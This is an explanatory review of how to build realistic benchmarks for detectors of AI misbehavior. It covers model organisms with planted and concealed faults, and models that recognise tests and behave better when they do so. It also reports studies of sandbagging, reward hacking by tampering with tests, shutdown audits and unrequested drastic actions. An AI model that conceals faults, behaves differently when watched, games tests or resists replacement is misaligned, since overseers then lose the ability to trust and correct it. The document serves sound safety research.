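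The best method, which looks for a direction in the model's internal states, scored 12% out of a possible 48%. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 4%, although it was more accurate on familiar data (94% against 86%). The best method was close to guessing or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts. As with WILDS, selecting hard cases exaggerates how fragile the methods are.

GENIES shows one way the analogy can fail. Someone who had seen only the large shifts would have predicted far too much generalization across the probing shifts. Larger models also generalized better across large shifts but not, on average, across probing ones. A forecast about an unobservable shift therefore depends on knowing which observable shifts it resembles.

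The analogy could also fail because a model can do well on every GENIES task by imitating human judgment, which may not work where humans can't judge. If developers train another model to score well with the reward model, that model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so the reward model's worst-case performance matters more than its average. No GENIES example comes from a model trying to hide something. Benchmark builders can test part of the analogy by holding out the top step and checking whether results on the lower steps predict which methods do best on it.

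GENIES is more encouraging about the capability dimension. Across the 69 shifts, the correlation with LLaMA-30B's accuracy was 0.95 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.74 for a 3-billion-parameter model. Small models may therefore be adequate stand-ins for somewhat larger ones. But all of these models were within about a factor of ten in size, so this is weak evidence about much larger gaps.

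### Realism has no single order

An obvious objection to the scheme is that realism has several dimensions. A mild fault that arose by itself in a weak chatbot is more realistic in its origin than scheming that researchers trained into a strong agent, but less realistic in almost every other way. Any ranking of the two depends on how much weight each dimension gets.

Not every pair of conditions can be ranked by realism, but a benchmark doesn't have to rank them all. It can use the rule that one condition is higher than another if it is at least as close to the target on every dimension and closer on at least one. For example, three origins (prompted, fine-tuned in, mixed into post-training), three task formats (question, chat, agent) and two model sizes make 18 conditions and 153 pairs. The rule orders 90 of these pairs and leaves 63 unordered. A ladder is any path through the conditions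 on which each step is higher than the last. Many paths qualify, so the builder should publish the settings of every step and not only its number.

### Ladder or grid

The easiest way to step through these 18 conditions is to change several factors at once. The benchmark might start with a small model prompted to lie in answer to single questions, then use the same model fine-tuned to lie in chats, and end with a large agent that had the fault mixed into its post-training. This requires testing only three conditions, but if the score collapses on the last one, nobody can tell which change caused it.

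The full grid answers the question at a price. With 200 bad and 200 good transcripts per cell, 18 cells need 7,200 labeled transcripts. They also need four trained models for every fault, because two of the origins require training at each of two sizes. Varying each dimension alone from a common base takes 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells:

| Cell | Origin | Format | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Prompted | Question | Small |
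| 2 | **Fine-tuned in** | Question | Small |
| 3 | **Mixed into post-training** | Question | Small |
| 4 | Prompted | **Chat** | Small |
| 5 | Prompted | **Agent** | Small |
| 6 | Prompted | Question | **Large** |

This design needs 2,400 transcripts and two trained models per fault. Each difference from the base now has one cause. However, the design leaves out the condition closest to the target, the large agent with the fault mixed into its post-training, and changes can have combined effects that don't show up when each is tested alone.

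*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built a grid of models by planting 14 faults, such as flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties, in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. It planted each fault in two ways, with example chats that showed the fault or with invented documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, again in two ways. One method used only answers with the confessions edited out, and the stronger one also penalized the original confessions. The full grid has 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

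An investigating agent then tried to name each model's fault. On the document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, its success rate rose from 40.2% to 86.6% when it got a tool that has the subject model continue many different pieces of raw text. With the stronger concealment training, its success rate with the tool was still 82.6%. On models trained with example chats, the tool's gain was modest under the weaker concealment training and largely disappeared under the stronger kind. Testing only one change at a time from the document-trained base would have missed this loss. The cause is uncertain because Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools on 12 models that all had the weaker concealment training, so the stronger kind was both harder and less familiar.

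A seventh cell, with every dimension at its highest setting, gives a rough check for such combinations. Suppose the AUROC is 0.95 at the base and falls by 0.10 with the most realistic origin, 0.05 with the agent format and 0.02 with the larger model. If these drops simply add up, the seventh cell should have an AUROC of 0.78. If the measured value is 0.65, the dimensions probably amplify each other's effects.

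Another option is to change one dimension at a time and keep each change, which reaches the top condition in six cells. Each drop in the score then has one cause, but its size may depend on the order of the changes, and there are 30 possible orders. Most teams could reasonably compromise by running the short ladder first and adding single-change cells only between the two steps where the score drops most.

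### How far to trust constructed models

On most steps the subject model is a model organism, and researchers disagree about how much can be learned from such models. The blog post *Three types of model organism* sorts them by purpose. Natural model organisms come from a plausible change to a normal training pipeline and show how a fault could emerge. Constructed ones are trained directly to have the fault, in a way that no developer would train a product. Worst-case ones are meant to be harder than the real problem, so a defense that works on them should also work in reality.

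One commenter objected that a model organism can show that a failure exists but never that it doesn't. The post's author agreed that the worst-case argument requires a good reason to believe that the organism is harder. A benchmark should therefore report worst-case organisms separately from the steps of realism, since they are chosen for difficulty. The post puts AuditBench in the worst-case class.

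*A pragmatic vision for interpretability* leaves constructed models off its list of dependable research settings, arguing that they are so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalize. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes such a quirk in several AuditBench models, which bring up passages about their fictional persona unprompted. *A pragmatic vision* holds work on constructed models to a higher standard of justification, while a stricter version of this view would treat only naturally arising faults as informative.

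A reply, *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot*, argues that constructed problems will often resemble future risks better than today's natural problems do, because future models will be expensive to evaluate, aware of their situation and possibly scheming. For example, auditors can currently learn a lot by writing the first words of a model's answer and letting it continue. A more capable model might notice the trick, and researchers can test for this now by teaching a model organism about it. In the discussion that followed, the sceptic of model organisms accepted those built to test one specific prediction, and the critic agreed that open-ended exploration works better on natural models.

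Others hope that using diverse model organisms can make up for their artificiality. *Three types of model organism* argues that if several independent ways of constructing a fault lead to the same behavior, the real system is more likely to show it too. Similarly, a detector that works across many construction methods can't be relying on a quirk of one of them, though it could rely on a quirk they share. AuditBench's 56 models have the same base model and the same fictional persona, so they are far from 56 independent tests. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* uses only four kinds of organism, but they are more varied, and include models that flatter and models that exploit loopholes in their reward. Even a very diverse set can't establish that real faults fall within the range it covers.

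A benchmark that includes both constructed and natural faults can help settle this dispute by testing whether the detectors that do best on constructed faults also do best on natural ones. If they do, that is some reason to trust results from the constructed steps. So far, this test is possible only for the milder faults that occur naturally today.

### What can fill the top step

The best current material comes from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that ChatGPT users had with an earlier model, cut each one after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four OpenAI releases.

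The simulated conversations predicted real behavior fairly well. When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least half between releases, the method predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this gap came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from using an older model's conversations.

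A builder could use the same procedure to collect test transcripts for detectors. The main obstacle is that the cases are rare. Even at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 conversations, finding 100 cases takes about 284,000 conversations, and Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. The labels are another problem, because scoring a detector against a grader's verdicts partly measures how well it agrees with the grader. The builder can reduce this problem by letting the grader read the subject model's private reasoning, hiding that reasoning from the detector, and having people check a sample of the labels.

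Researchers outside the large companies can start from public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their test with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts made with WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. For coding agents, Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real public sessions midway. A second model then simulated the user and the computer and steered each session toward one of three temptations, such as using a colleague's password found in a nearby file after the agent's own had failed. The situations were staged, but nobody told the three models being tested to misbehave. Three temptations and three models made 900 tests. The models used the colleague's password in only 1 to 6 of every 100 sessions, so a benchmark for detecting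 that fault would need many more sessions.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) describes two ways to bring simulated agent tasks closer to real use. In the first, the simulator drafts several versions of each action and revises them using advice from a copy of the subject model on what would look more real. In the second, the subject model runs in software that imitates a deployed coding agent. Combining the two techniques improved realism more than using either alone.

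A test built from real data can still be unrealistic if selection removes what made the data realistic. Vishwarupe and colleagues scored benchmarks on how well they capture eight features of real interaction, such as how a model handles an unclear request. Chatbot Arena, which collects users' votes on live conversations, got some credit on four features. Arena-Hard, which filters prompts from the same source, got credit on one.

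The top step can also include individual documented incidents, such as the July 2026 security incident that *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) followed up on.

### A template

The following ladder suits a detector of dishonest behavior in coding agents. The definition of the fault should stay the same throughout.

| Step | Origin of the fault | Task | Subject models | Source of the labels |
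|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A prompt asks for it | Single coding questions | Two small open models | The prompt, checked against each answer |
| 2 | Fine-tuned in, by at least two recipes | Chats about code | The same two | The known fault, checked in each transcript |
| 3 | Mixed into normal post-training | Agent tasks with simulated tools | The same two and a larger one | The known fault, checked in each transcript |
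| 4 | Unprompted, in a staged situation | Continuations of real sessions | Released models | A judge for that one fault, with human checks |
| 5 | Unprompted, in ordinary use | Resampled real sessions and documented incidents | The model to be deployed, or the closest available | A grader that sees the reasoning, with human checks |

A team with less money can merge steps 2 and 3. On both steps, it is worth training half of the model organisms to deny the fault and reporting their results separately. The models on steps 4 and 5 may not try to hide anything, which alone could make a detector score higher there than on step 3.

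## Measuring how realistic each step is

Each step in the template is supposed to look more like real use than the one below it. Builders need to check this, because changes meant to make a test more realistic often don't. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes one example. The researchers used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which an auditor model plays the user and simulates the computer for the model being tested. They gave the auditor a generator that writes opening messages in the style of real users. When a judge saw only the opening messages, it picked the auditor's message as the real one 47% of the time, up from 23% without the generator. The generator did not help over whole conversations, where the judge still detected the harmful topics and how tidily each story unfolded.

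If the steps are in the wrong order, the scores are misleading. For example, if step 4 looks more staged than step 3, a detector that does equally well on both will appear to cope with added realism even though none was added.

### Environment and task

A model can recognize a test by its environment, such as files that are too clean or tool results that contradict each other, or by its task, such as an unlikely chance to prevent its own shutdown. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* separates the two by holding the task fixed. Its researchers summarized colleagues' real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then used a simulator to simulate the same tasks. Any remaining difference between the simulated and original sessions comes from the environment. Since the environment nearly passed this check, the model probably recognized the sabotage scenarios as tests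 by their tasks.

According to the case study, some task-driven awareness may be unavoidable because models probably don't yet face such high-stakes situations in deployment. This awareness matters less if the same tasks occur in deployment, because the model would be equally suspicious there. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models and likewise found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than on how realistic the scenario looked.

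### What models say, and what they notice

The simplest measure of realism is how often the subject model says, in its reasoning or its answer, that it might be in a test. Each such statement is direct evidence, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less often than Opus 4.5 (2.3% vs. 11.0%), but when asked afterwards it identified tests far more often (45.5% vs. 12.5%). Anyone who counted only the spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the tests had become more convincing. The count also depends on how much of the model's reasoning the evaluator can read. The UK case study recorded no mentions from GPT-5, whose reasoning the evaluators could not see.

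Unspoken awareness of being tested can still affect behavior. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained a model to add type hints (annotations in Python code) more often in tests than in deployment. They then resampled its reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. A 7.0-point gap in type hint use persisted, and in a smaller replication with another model the gap was 65.3 points.

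Activation probes don't yet detect unspoken test awareness reliably enough to order the steps of a benchmark. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print the sign § in its answer when it recognizes a test, and to avoid mentioning the test in its reasoning. They used the sign to label each conversation, then tried ten linear probes and two other kinds of method for reading a model's internal states. None predicted the sign reliably, although conspicuous cues gave the tests away, which made this a fairly easy case. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared a probe's score for each prompt with how clearly the model said it was in a test. Across six open models, the correlation never exceeded 0.19.

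Another way to measure realism is to show a judge, usually a language model, one transcript and ask for a rating from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* that the ratings clustered around a few values, with large gaps between them. Their judge also rated some real coding sessions as tests, with high confidence. These ratings can't show whether step 3 is slightly more realistic than step 2.

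### Realism win rate

Kissane and colleagues therefore preferred the realism win rate. They paired each audit transcript with every transcript in a set of real ones. The judge was told that one of the two came from a test and picked the more realistic one.

They used two sets of real transcripts. One held 25 of Kissane's Claude Code sessions. The other held 10 Claude Code transcripts, 10 harmful requests from WildChat, and 10 WildChat conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations.

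The main experiment tested for reward hacking, which here means making a failing test pass by tampering with it instead of fixing the program. In each of five scenarios, the code had a bug, but the test also contained a requirement that no fix could satisfy. The user asked the subject model not to change the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, subject model and judge. Each condition had 50 audits, ten per scenario. In one condition, the auditor could use a library of system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments.

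| Audit | Condition | Average realism win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Standard Petri | 4.6% |
| Reward hacking | With real prompts, tools and codebases | 32.8% |
| Shutdown | With real resources | Near 0% |
| Shutdown | Scenario rewritten | 15.0% |
| Shutdown | Scenario rewritten, with real resources | 19.3% |

In the shutdown audits, the subject model learned that a newer model was about to replace it, and it could interfere. Real resources helped little in this scenario, but rewriting it in more detail helped considerably, so the task was apparently the limiting factor. Real resources did consistently improve three harmless coding audits, which supports the view that they make the environment more realistic. Codebases that matched the scenario less closely worked only slightly worse.

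Greater realism did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests. With 50 audits per condition, a true difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, tampered slightly more often in the realistic audits, but the error bars were wide.

### How to read a win rate

Suppose a judge compares one audit transcript with 25 real ones and picks the audit as the more realistic 8 times. The win rate is 8/25 = 32%. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

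1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68 / 25) ≈ 0.18,

which gives an interval from about 14% to 50%. But all 25 pairs share the same audit transcript, and a single slip in it, such as an impossible date, can lose many of them at once. The margin covers luck in the choice of real transcripts and not luck in which audit transcript the judge happened to see.

A step therefore needs several audits. For ten audits with 25 comparisons each, the same formula understates the margin, giving only 6 points, because it treats all 250 comparisons as independent even though each audit is used in 25 of them. If the ten audits' win rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin for their average is about 14 points. The audits also share the same 25 real transcripts, so if one of those looks fake, every audit will tend to beat it. A builder can allow for both kinds of overlap by repeatedly redrawing the audits and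 the real transcripts at random, with replacement, and recording how much the average varies.

The target win rate is 50%, because a judge that can't tell tests from real use has to guess. A higher figure means that the judge can tell the two groups apart but has the labels the wrong way round. In one experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, standard Petri audits had a win rate of 66% when Haiku 4.5 was both subject model and judge, and a technique for improving realism raised this to 83%, which is further from the target.

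A test may be unable to reach even a 50% win rate if the real transcripts are milder than it is. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with each other, it rated harmful chats least realistic and coding sessions most realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A useful baseline is how often real transcripts of the same kind as the test win against the rest of the set. If real harmful chats win only 25% of their comparisons, a harmful audit that wins 20% is nearly as convincing as they are.

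The order of presentation matters too. In *Measuring eval awareness*, Menon found that judges considered an audit transcript more realistic when it came second in the pair, by 30 to 43 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 7 to 9 points for Opus 4.5. Showing every pair in both orders balances this effect but doesn't remove it, because a judge that always picked the second transcript would then produce a win rate of exactly 50%. The builder should therefore also report how often the judge changes its answer when the order changes.

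Menon also had the same judges rate each transcript on its own, from 0 to 10. No audit transcript had a higher average rating than any real one, which would imply a win rate of 0%. When the judges compared transcripts in pairs, with the order balanced, the audits won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. Menon leaves open which setting better reflects the awareness that matters. Neither quite matches the setting of a subject model, which sees one conversation and usually isn't asked about it. The absolute level of a win rate therefore means little on its own. Comparisons between conditions seem safer, since real resources made the audits more realistic by all three measures in Kissane and colleagues' study.

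### Newer models are harder to fool

Ahlqvist and colleagues used each subject model as the judge of its own audits, because what matters is whether that model can recognize the test. They treat a model's stated awareness of being tested as a lower bound on its actual awareness, and its performance as a judge as closer to an upper bound. Repeatedly revising the auditor's actions raised the win rate from 10% to 26% with Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% with Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% with GPT-5.5.

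They also repeated the UK institute's check on the environment by re-creating 50 real Claude Code sessions from their opening messages and comparing each re-creation with the original. On Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, no single technique reached a win rate of 20%. The simulators and measures differ from those in the UK study, so the two studies don't establish a clear trend, but an environment that passed with the models of 2025 may not pass with those of late 2026. A benchmark needs new realism measurements whenever it adds a stronger subject model.

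As the auditor's actions became more realistic, the audits also drifted from their instructions. With GPT-5.5 as the subject model, a score for keeping to the intended test fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. A transcript can look real but be useless as a test if the temptation never arises. The realism gains persisted on the audits that stayed close to their instructions, so drift does not explain them.

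### How awareness distorts a comparison between defenses

Test awareness is most likely to make a benchmark favor the wrong defense when the defense is alignment training. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs, and developers try two training methods. Method A cuts the rate to 8% everywhere. Method B only teaches the model to behave well when it recognizes a test. The model recognizes the test in 90% of runs on step 2 and 30% on step 5.

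| | Misbehavior on step 2 | Misbehavior on step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 20% | 20% |
| Method A | 8% | 8% |
| Method B | 2% | 14% |

Method B looks four times as good as Method A on step 2, but its advantage has disappeared by step 5. In deployment, where there is no test to recognize, Method B would do nothing.

Some evidence suggests that real training has effects of this kind. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses an experiment from Anthropic's report on Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, several of them related to fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed some of these features, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Heidari and colleagues cite similar work suggesting that models trained against scheming may improve partly because they recognize the test.

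Other studies find smaller effects. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* compared models' answers to the same prompts when their reasoning mentioned testing and when it didn't. The answers hardly differed across eight open models and four benchmarks. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) adjusted models' awareness of being tested by changing their internal states, and the effect on safety behavior varied by model.

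The direction of the effect also varies. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its boundaries. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' audits, added realism increased concerning behavior in Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 but reduced it in GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's worst behavior in the standard audits was often drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and it had fewer opportunities for this in the realistic audits. So no single correction for awareness will work for every model.

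A model's dependence on test cues may be incidental or strategic. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the incidental kind as an ordinary failure to generalize, in which good behavior depends on quirks of the test. In the strategic kind, the model uses the cues to pursue different objectives in different settings. Both produce the same behavior inside the test, so a builder can't conclude from a gap between steps that the model is scheming.

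A builder with access to the subject model's internal states can suppress its awareness of being tested and repeat the test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* did this by adding a fixed vector to the activations of a model organism that had learned to behave differently in tests. If Method B's score then falls sharply and Method A's doesn't, Method B probably relied on that awareness. A random vector of the same size should serve as a control, since any large intervention can disturb a model.

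If a benchmark for detectors takes its bad transcripts from staged temptations and its good ones from ordinary sessions, an activation probe can score well by detecting that the subject model has recognized a test. That signal would be missing when a model misbehaves in real use. Test awareness can also reduce the number of bad transcripts, because a model that recognizes a test may behave well. The remaining ones would then come mostly from runs in which the model did not recognize the test.

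### A procedure for builders

The real transcripts should match the target case in subject, length and stakes. Otherwise, the judge can rely on those differences instead of assessing realism. When Kissane and colleagues hid one audit among many real chats, the judge's response mentioned that the audit was longer than the rest. For the coding ladder, a builder could ask several teams to donate agent sessions, including some involving outages, security fixes or data deletion. Kissane and colleagues list their small, narrow sets of 25 and 30 transcripts as a limitation, so a hundred or more would be better. For chat assistants, WildChat can stand in for private logs.

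Evaluators should hold back some of the real transcripts until the test is finished. Ahlqvist and colleagues generated several versions of each audit and picked the most realistic. With Opus 4.8, the chosen versions had a win rate of 4.6% on the comparisons used to pick them but only 1.6% on held-out comparisons, no better than the 2.0% of a standard audit.

Even a perfect win rate wouldn't show that a situation is common. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, points out that finding situations that trigger a fault doesn't show how likely those situations are in the real world. Estimating that likelihood requires data from real users or good simulations of them.

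A benchmark should use at least two judges, one a strong model that judges every step and the other the step's own subject model. In the experiment in which Haiku 4.5 gave standard audits a win rate of 66%, Sonnet 4.6 gave them 12% and Opus 4.7 gave them 3%. Kissane and colleagues found that the choice of judge made a dramatic difference and the choice of subject model did not. With only the subject models as judges, a ladder that runs from small models to large ones could therefore seem to lose realism toward the top merely because its judges improve, which could reverse the apparent order of the steps. The UK case study also varied the wording of the question across eight prompts, which guards against a result that depends on one phrasing.

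When a higher step has a lower win rate than the one below it, the builder should first check whether the difference is larger than the noise. With ten audits per step and the same spread as before, gaps of less than about 19 points could be chance. Forty audits per step would lower that threshold to about 9 points.

If the gap is real, the judge's reasoning may show which details gave the test away. The builder can also re-create a few real tasks in the same environment to find out whether the environment is at fault. If it is, using real prompts, tools and codebases can improve it. If the problem is the task, the builder can rewrite the scenario or choose a more ordinary temptation.

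Some reversals don't justify changing the order. A transcript may not show how a fault got into the model, so the win rate is a poor measure of the difference between a fault that researchers fine-tuned in and one that they mixed into post-training. In the template, a lower win rate on step 3 than on step 2 would more likely mean that the simulated tools look fake. Step 3's fault would still have the more realistic origin, but step 3 would be less realistic in another respect, so the two steps would have no clear order. A builder who can't repair the tools should report the two steps side by side with their win rates, and not attribute a change in score between them to realism. The builder should make these decisions before running any defense, so that the defenses' scores can't influence the order.

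## Checking that test models have the fault they are labelled with

A transcript can look real and still have the wrong label. Suppose a benchmark has 100 transcripts labeled as lies and 100 labeled as honest, but in 40 of those labeled as lies the model was just repeating a response it had memorized in training. A perfect lie detector would flag the other 60, for a recall of 60%. Its AUROC would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, because it would rank each of the 40 above an honest transcript only half the time. A crude detector that flags every false statement would have a recall of 100% and an AUROC of 1.0, so it would rank above the perfect detector on this benchmark.

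### Why a false statement may not be a lie

Smith and colleagues argue that existing tests of deception detectors may often have this problem. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A detector's score is informative only if the labels are right.
2. To label a transcript as strategic deception is to claim that the model believed one thing and said another in order to mislead somebody.
3. The transcript rarely proves this, because a reflex, a role or a changed belief could have produced the same words.
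4. These cases may have little in common with strategic deception inside the model, so a detector could work on them and fail on strategic deception, or the reverse.

The claim about internal differences is a conjecture, and nobody yet has the confirmed examples needed to test it.

The idea of a reflex comes from research on animals. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may be misleading its owner on purpose, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly skeptical, it is probably not thinking about what the owner believes. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably acting on reflex too. A builder can test for this by changing the situation so that the false statement would no longer fool anybody, and checking whether the model still makes it.

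Some cases are harder to classify. One model learned to summarize loan applications under a reward that favored certain nationalities and a monitor that penalized any mention of nationality. It began describing disfavored applicants more critically, which the monitor did not detect. This could be deliberate concealment or just a habit of wording, and the summaries alone don't show which.

Role-play is a common way to get lies out of models that are normally honest. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but included stage directions about snapping to attention, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would most likely send such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, but it rarely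 named them for prompts from real users. They caution that the question may have made the model suspicious.

A model may also take the prompt as an instruction to say something false. In an early version of another data set, the prompt contained a multiple-choice question about viruses and a statement that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon. A wrong answer was labelled as deception. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, which a model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to do.

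Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. Anthropic researchers who collected lies in 12 settings first asked each model what it believed and then put it under pressure. Labelling the later answer a lie assumes that the model's belief stayed the same when the prompt changed. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise, but telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it drop a MASK character. Gemini may therefore have believed that it was Qwen, in which case its claim was mistaken but not a lie.

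### Training a fault in does not settle the label

Model organisms can have these problems too, even though researchers know what they trained. Fine-tuning mainly shapes what a model does, and its beliefs may not change to match. Researchers can try to implant a belief by training the model on invented documents, but they then have to check whether the model holds it, using the same tests as for any other model. Training the organism to hide its belief makes checking even harder.

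Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they deny. One family comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform on tests (sandbagging). Its developers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues argue that if it is one of several tools for catching misbehavior, it may be enough that the test model does misbehave. But a claim about what a model believes needs evidence of that belief. In the coding ladder, the builder can get some of this evidence by comparing what the agent says with what it did. For example, an agent might edit a failing test and then report that the original test passed. A chatbot without tools can't provide this kind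 of evidence.

Another good sign is that the fault appears on tasks outside the training data where the hidden belief matters. Cooney and colleagues trained some models to believe that the user is female and others to believe that the user is male, and trained all of them to deny knowing. They then asked for translations into French, where the grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. Across a set of such tasks, the models built on one base model used the intended gender 60% of the time, and those built on another did so 78% of the time. An earlier test model that was meant to treat users as female still treated them as male 23% of the time. Researchers can also look for the belief in a model's written reasoning, if the model produces any.

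Whether a model passes such a test can depend on how it was trained. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents describing about 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit all but five of these biases. With preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, it exploited the five held-out biases too. A version trained only to imitate good examples did not. Both versions could be labelled "seeks high reward", but only the preference-trained one showed that it had learned more than a set of specific habits.

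A label can remain in doubt even after careful checks. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), one of eight test models underperforms at math and writes "I am trained to" in its reasoning, where other models write "I do" or "I know". A probe caught 5% of its lies at a 2% false positive rate. An activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's internal states, caught 18 of 282 (6%), compared with 13% to 99% for the other seven models. Either both tools miss the same kind of lie or the model doesn't represent its denials as lies. A benchmark should report such a model separately until someone determines which is true.

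### The training recipe

The way a fault was put into a model can determine whether a tool finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models three harmless habits: stating false facts about baking cakes, recommending Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject was war. They built 61 models with seven techniques, and another 96 by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. Most of the techniques add the habit after normal training, using example chats, invented documents or preference pairs. The most realistic technique mixes the preference pairs into the model's original post-training.

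The researchers matched the strength of each habit across recipes. For example, models with the cake habit stated a false fact in about 23% to 32% of relevant answers. They then tried to discover the habits with four interpretability tools. The average success rates of activation oracles show how much the recipe matters:

| How the model got the habit | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all recipes | 41.1% |
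| Direct training, preference pairs mixed into post-training | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on example chats | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on invented documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

With the more realistic recipe, scores were also low for steering, which means adding a direction to the model's internal states and looking at what it then writes. One exception was the logit lens, which translates internal states into likely next words and revealed the Italian-food habit fairly well in that version.

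Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order hardly changed the results, so chance in training explains little of the variation. Changing the base model or regenerating the training data did change the results, and a training recipe that made one habit hard to find often didn't hide another. Diluting the training data with unrelated examples, a common way to make test models more natural, had no consistent effect. Of eight comparisons, it made the habit harder to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four.

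Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models may be easy to interpret because their training text is stylistically odd. A distilled student is trained only on its teacher's answers, which mostly sound normal. If so, many published results on model organisms are too optimistic. The evidence comes from models of about one billion parameters with harmless habits, so the effect could differ considerably in size for deception in a large model. Distilled copies take few resources to make and are difficult test cases, but they aren't necessarily realistic, so a benchmark should report them separately, as it would worst-case organisms.

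### Collateral damage

A model organism can have the right fault and still be broken in other ways. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that one AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, versus 100% for the model it came from. Among 18,584 completions from models trained on invented documents, 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI system or laboratory in those documents. The researchers examined 300 of these mentions and judged 41% to be complete non sequiturs. About half of these also described the model's hidden fault as though it were a documented fact.

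In the comments, one of AuditBench's developers replied that these models, built on Qwen, had been trained without reasoning, which probably explains the broken format, and that the main AuditBench results came from Llama models. Another commenter thought "fried" was too strong, because a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow some instructions less well and the small losses on knowledge tests hardly matter. The commenter did agree that the faults were too conspicuous for a test of auditing. This problem matters most here, because an auditor could find the fault just by letting the model talk.

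Wang and colleagues propose comparing each organism with the model it came from on five measures:

| Measure | How to test it | Result for a natural organism |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate | Prompts with and without the trigger | High with it, low without it |
| Knowledge | Exam questions, including any special subject | Same as the original model |
| Chat quality | A judge grades ordinary conversations | Same as the original model |
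| Reasoning style | A judge tries to tell its math solutions from the original's | About 50% correct |
| Internal states | Translate the average difference from the original on ordinary web text into words | No words related to the fault |

A review of eleven earlier projects found that all reported the fault rate, but none fully reported chat quality. In one released set of test models, chat quality fell to 85.7% of the original model's score and naturalness of reasoning to 46.7%. Retraining with preference pairs recovered much of the loss.

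Attempts at repair can add new artifacts. Wang and colleagues mixed general chat data into the training of medical models with planted biases, and 11.1% of the resulting reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original. Blending the organism's weights with the original's worked better:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original + q × organism.

For one model with an age bias, the fault rate stayed about the same at q = 0.8 but fell below the required level at q = 0.6 and lower. Moving toward the original model also restored most of the lost medical accuracy.

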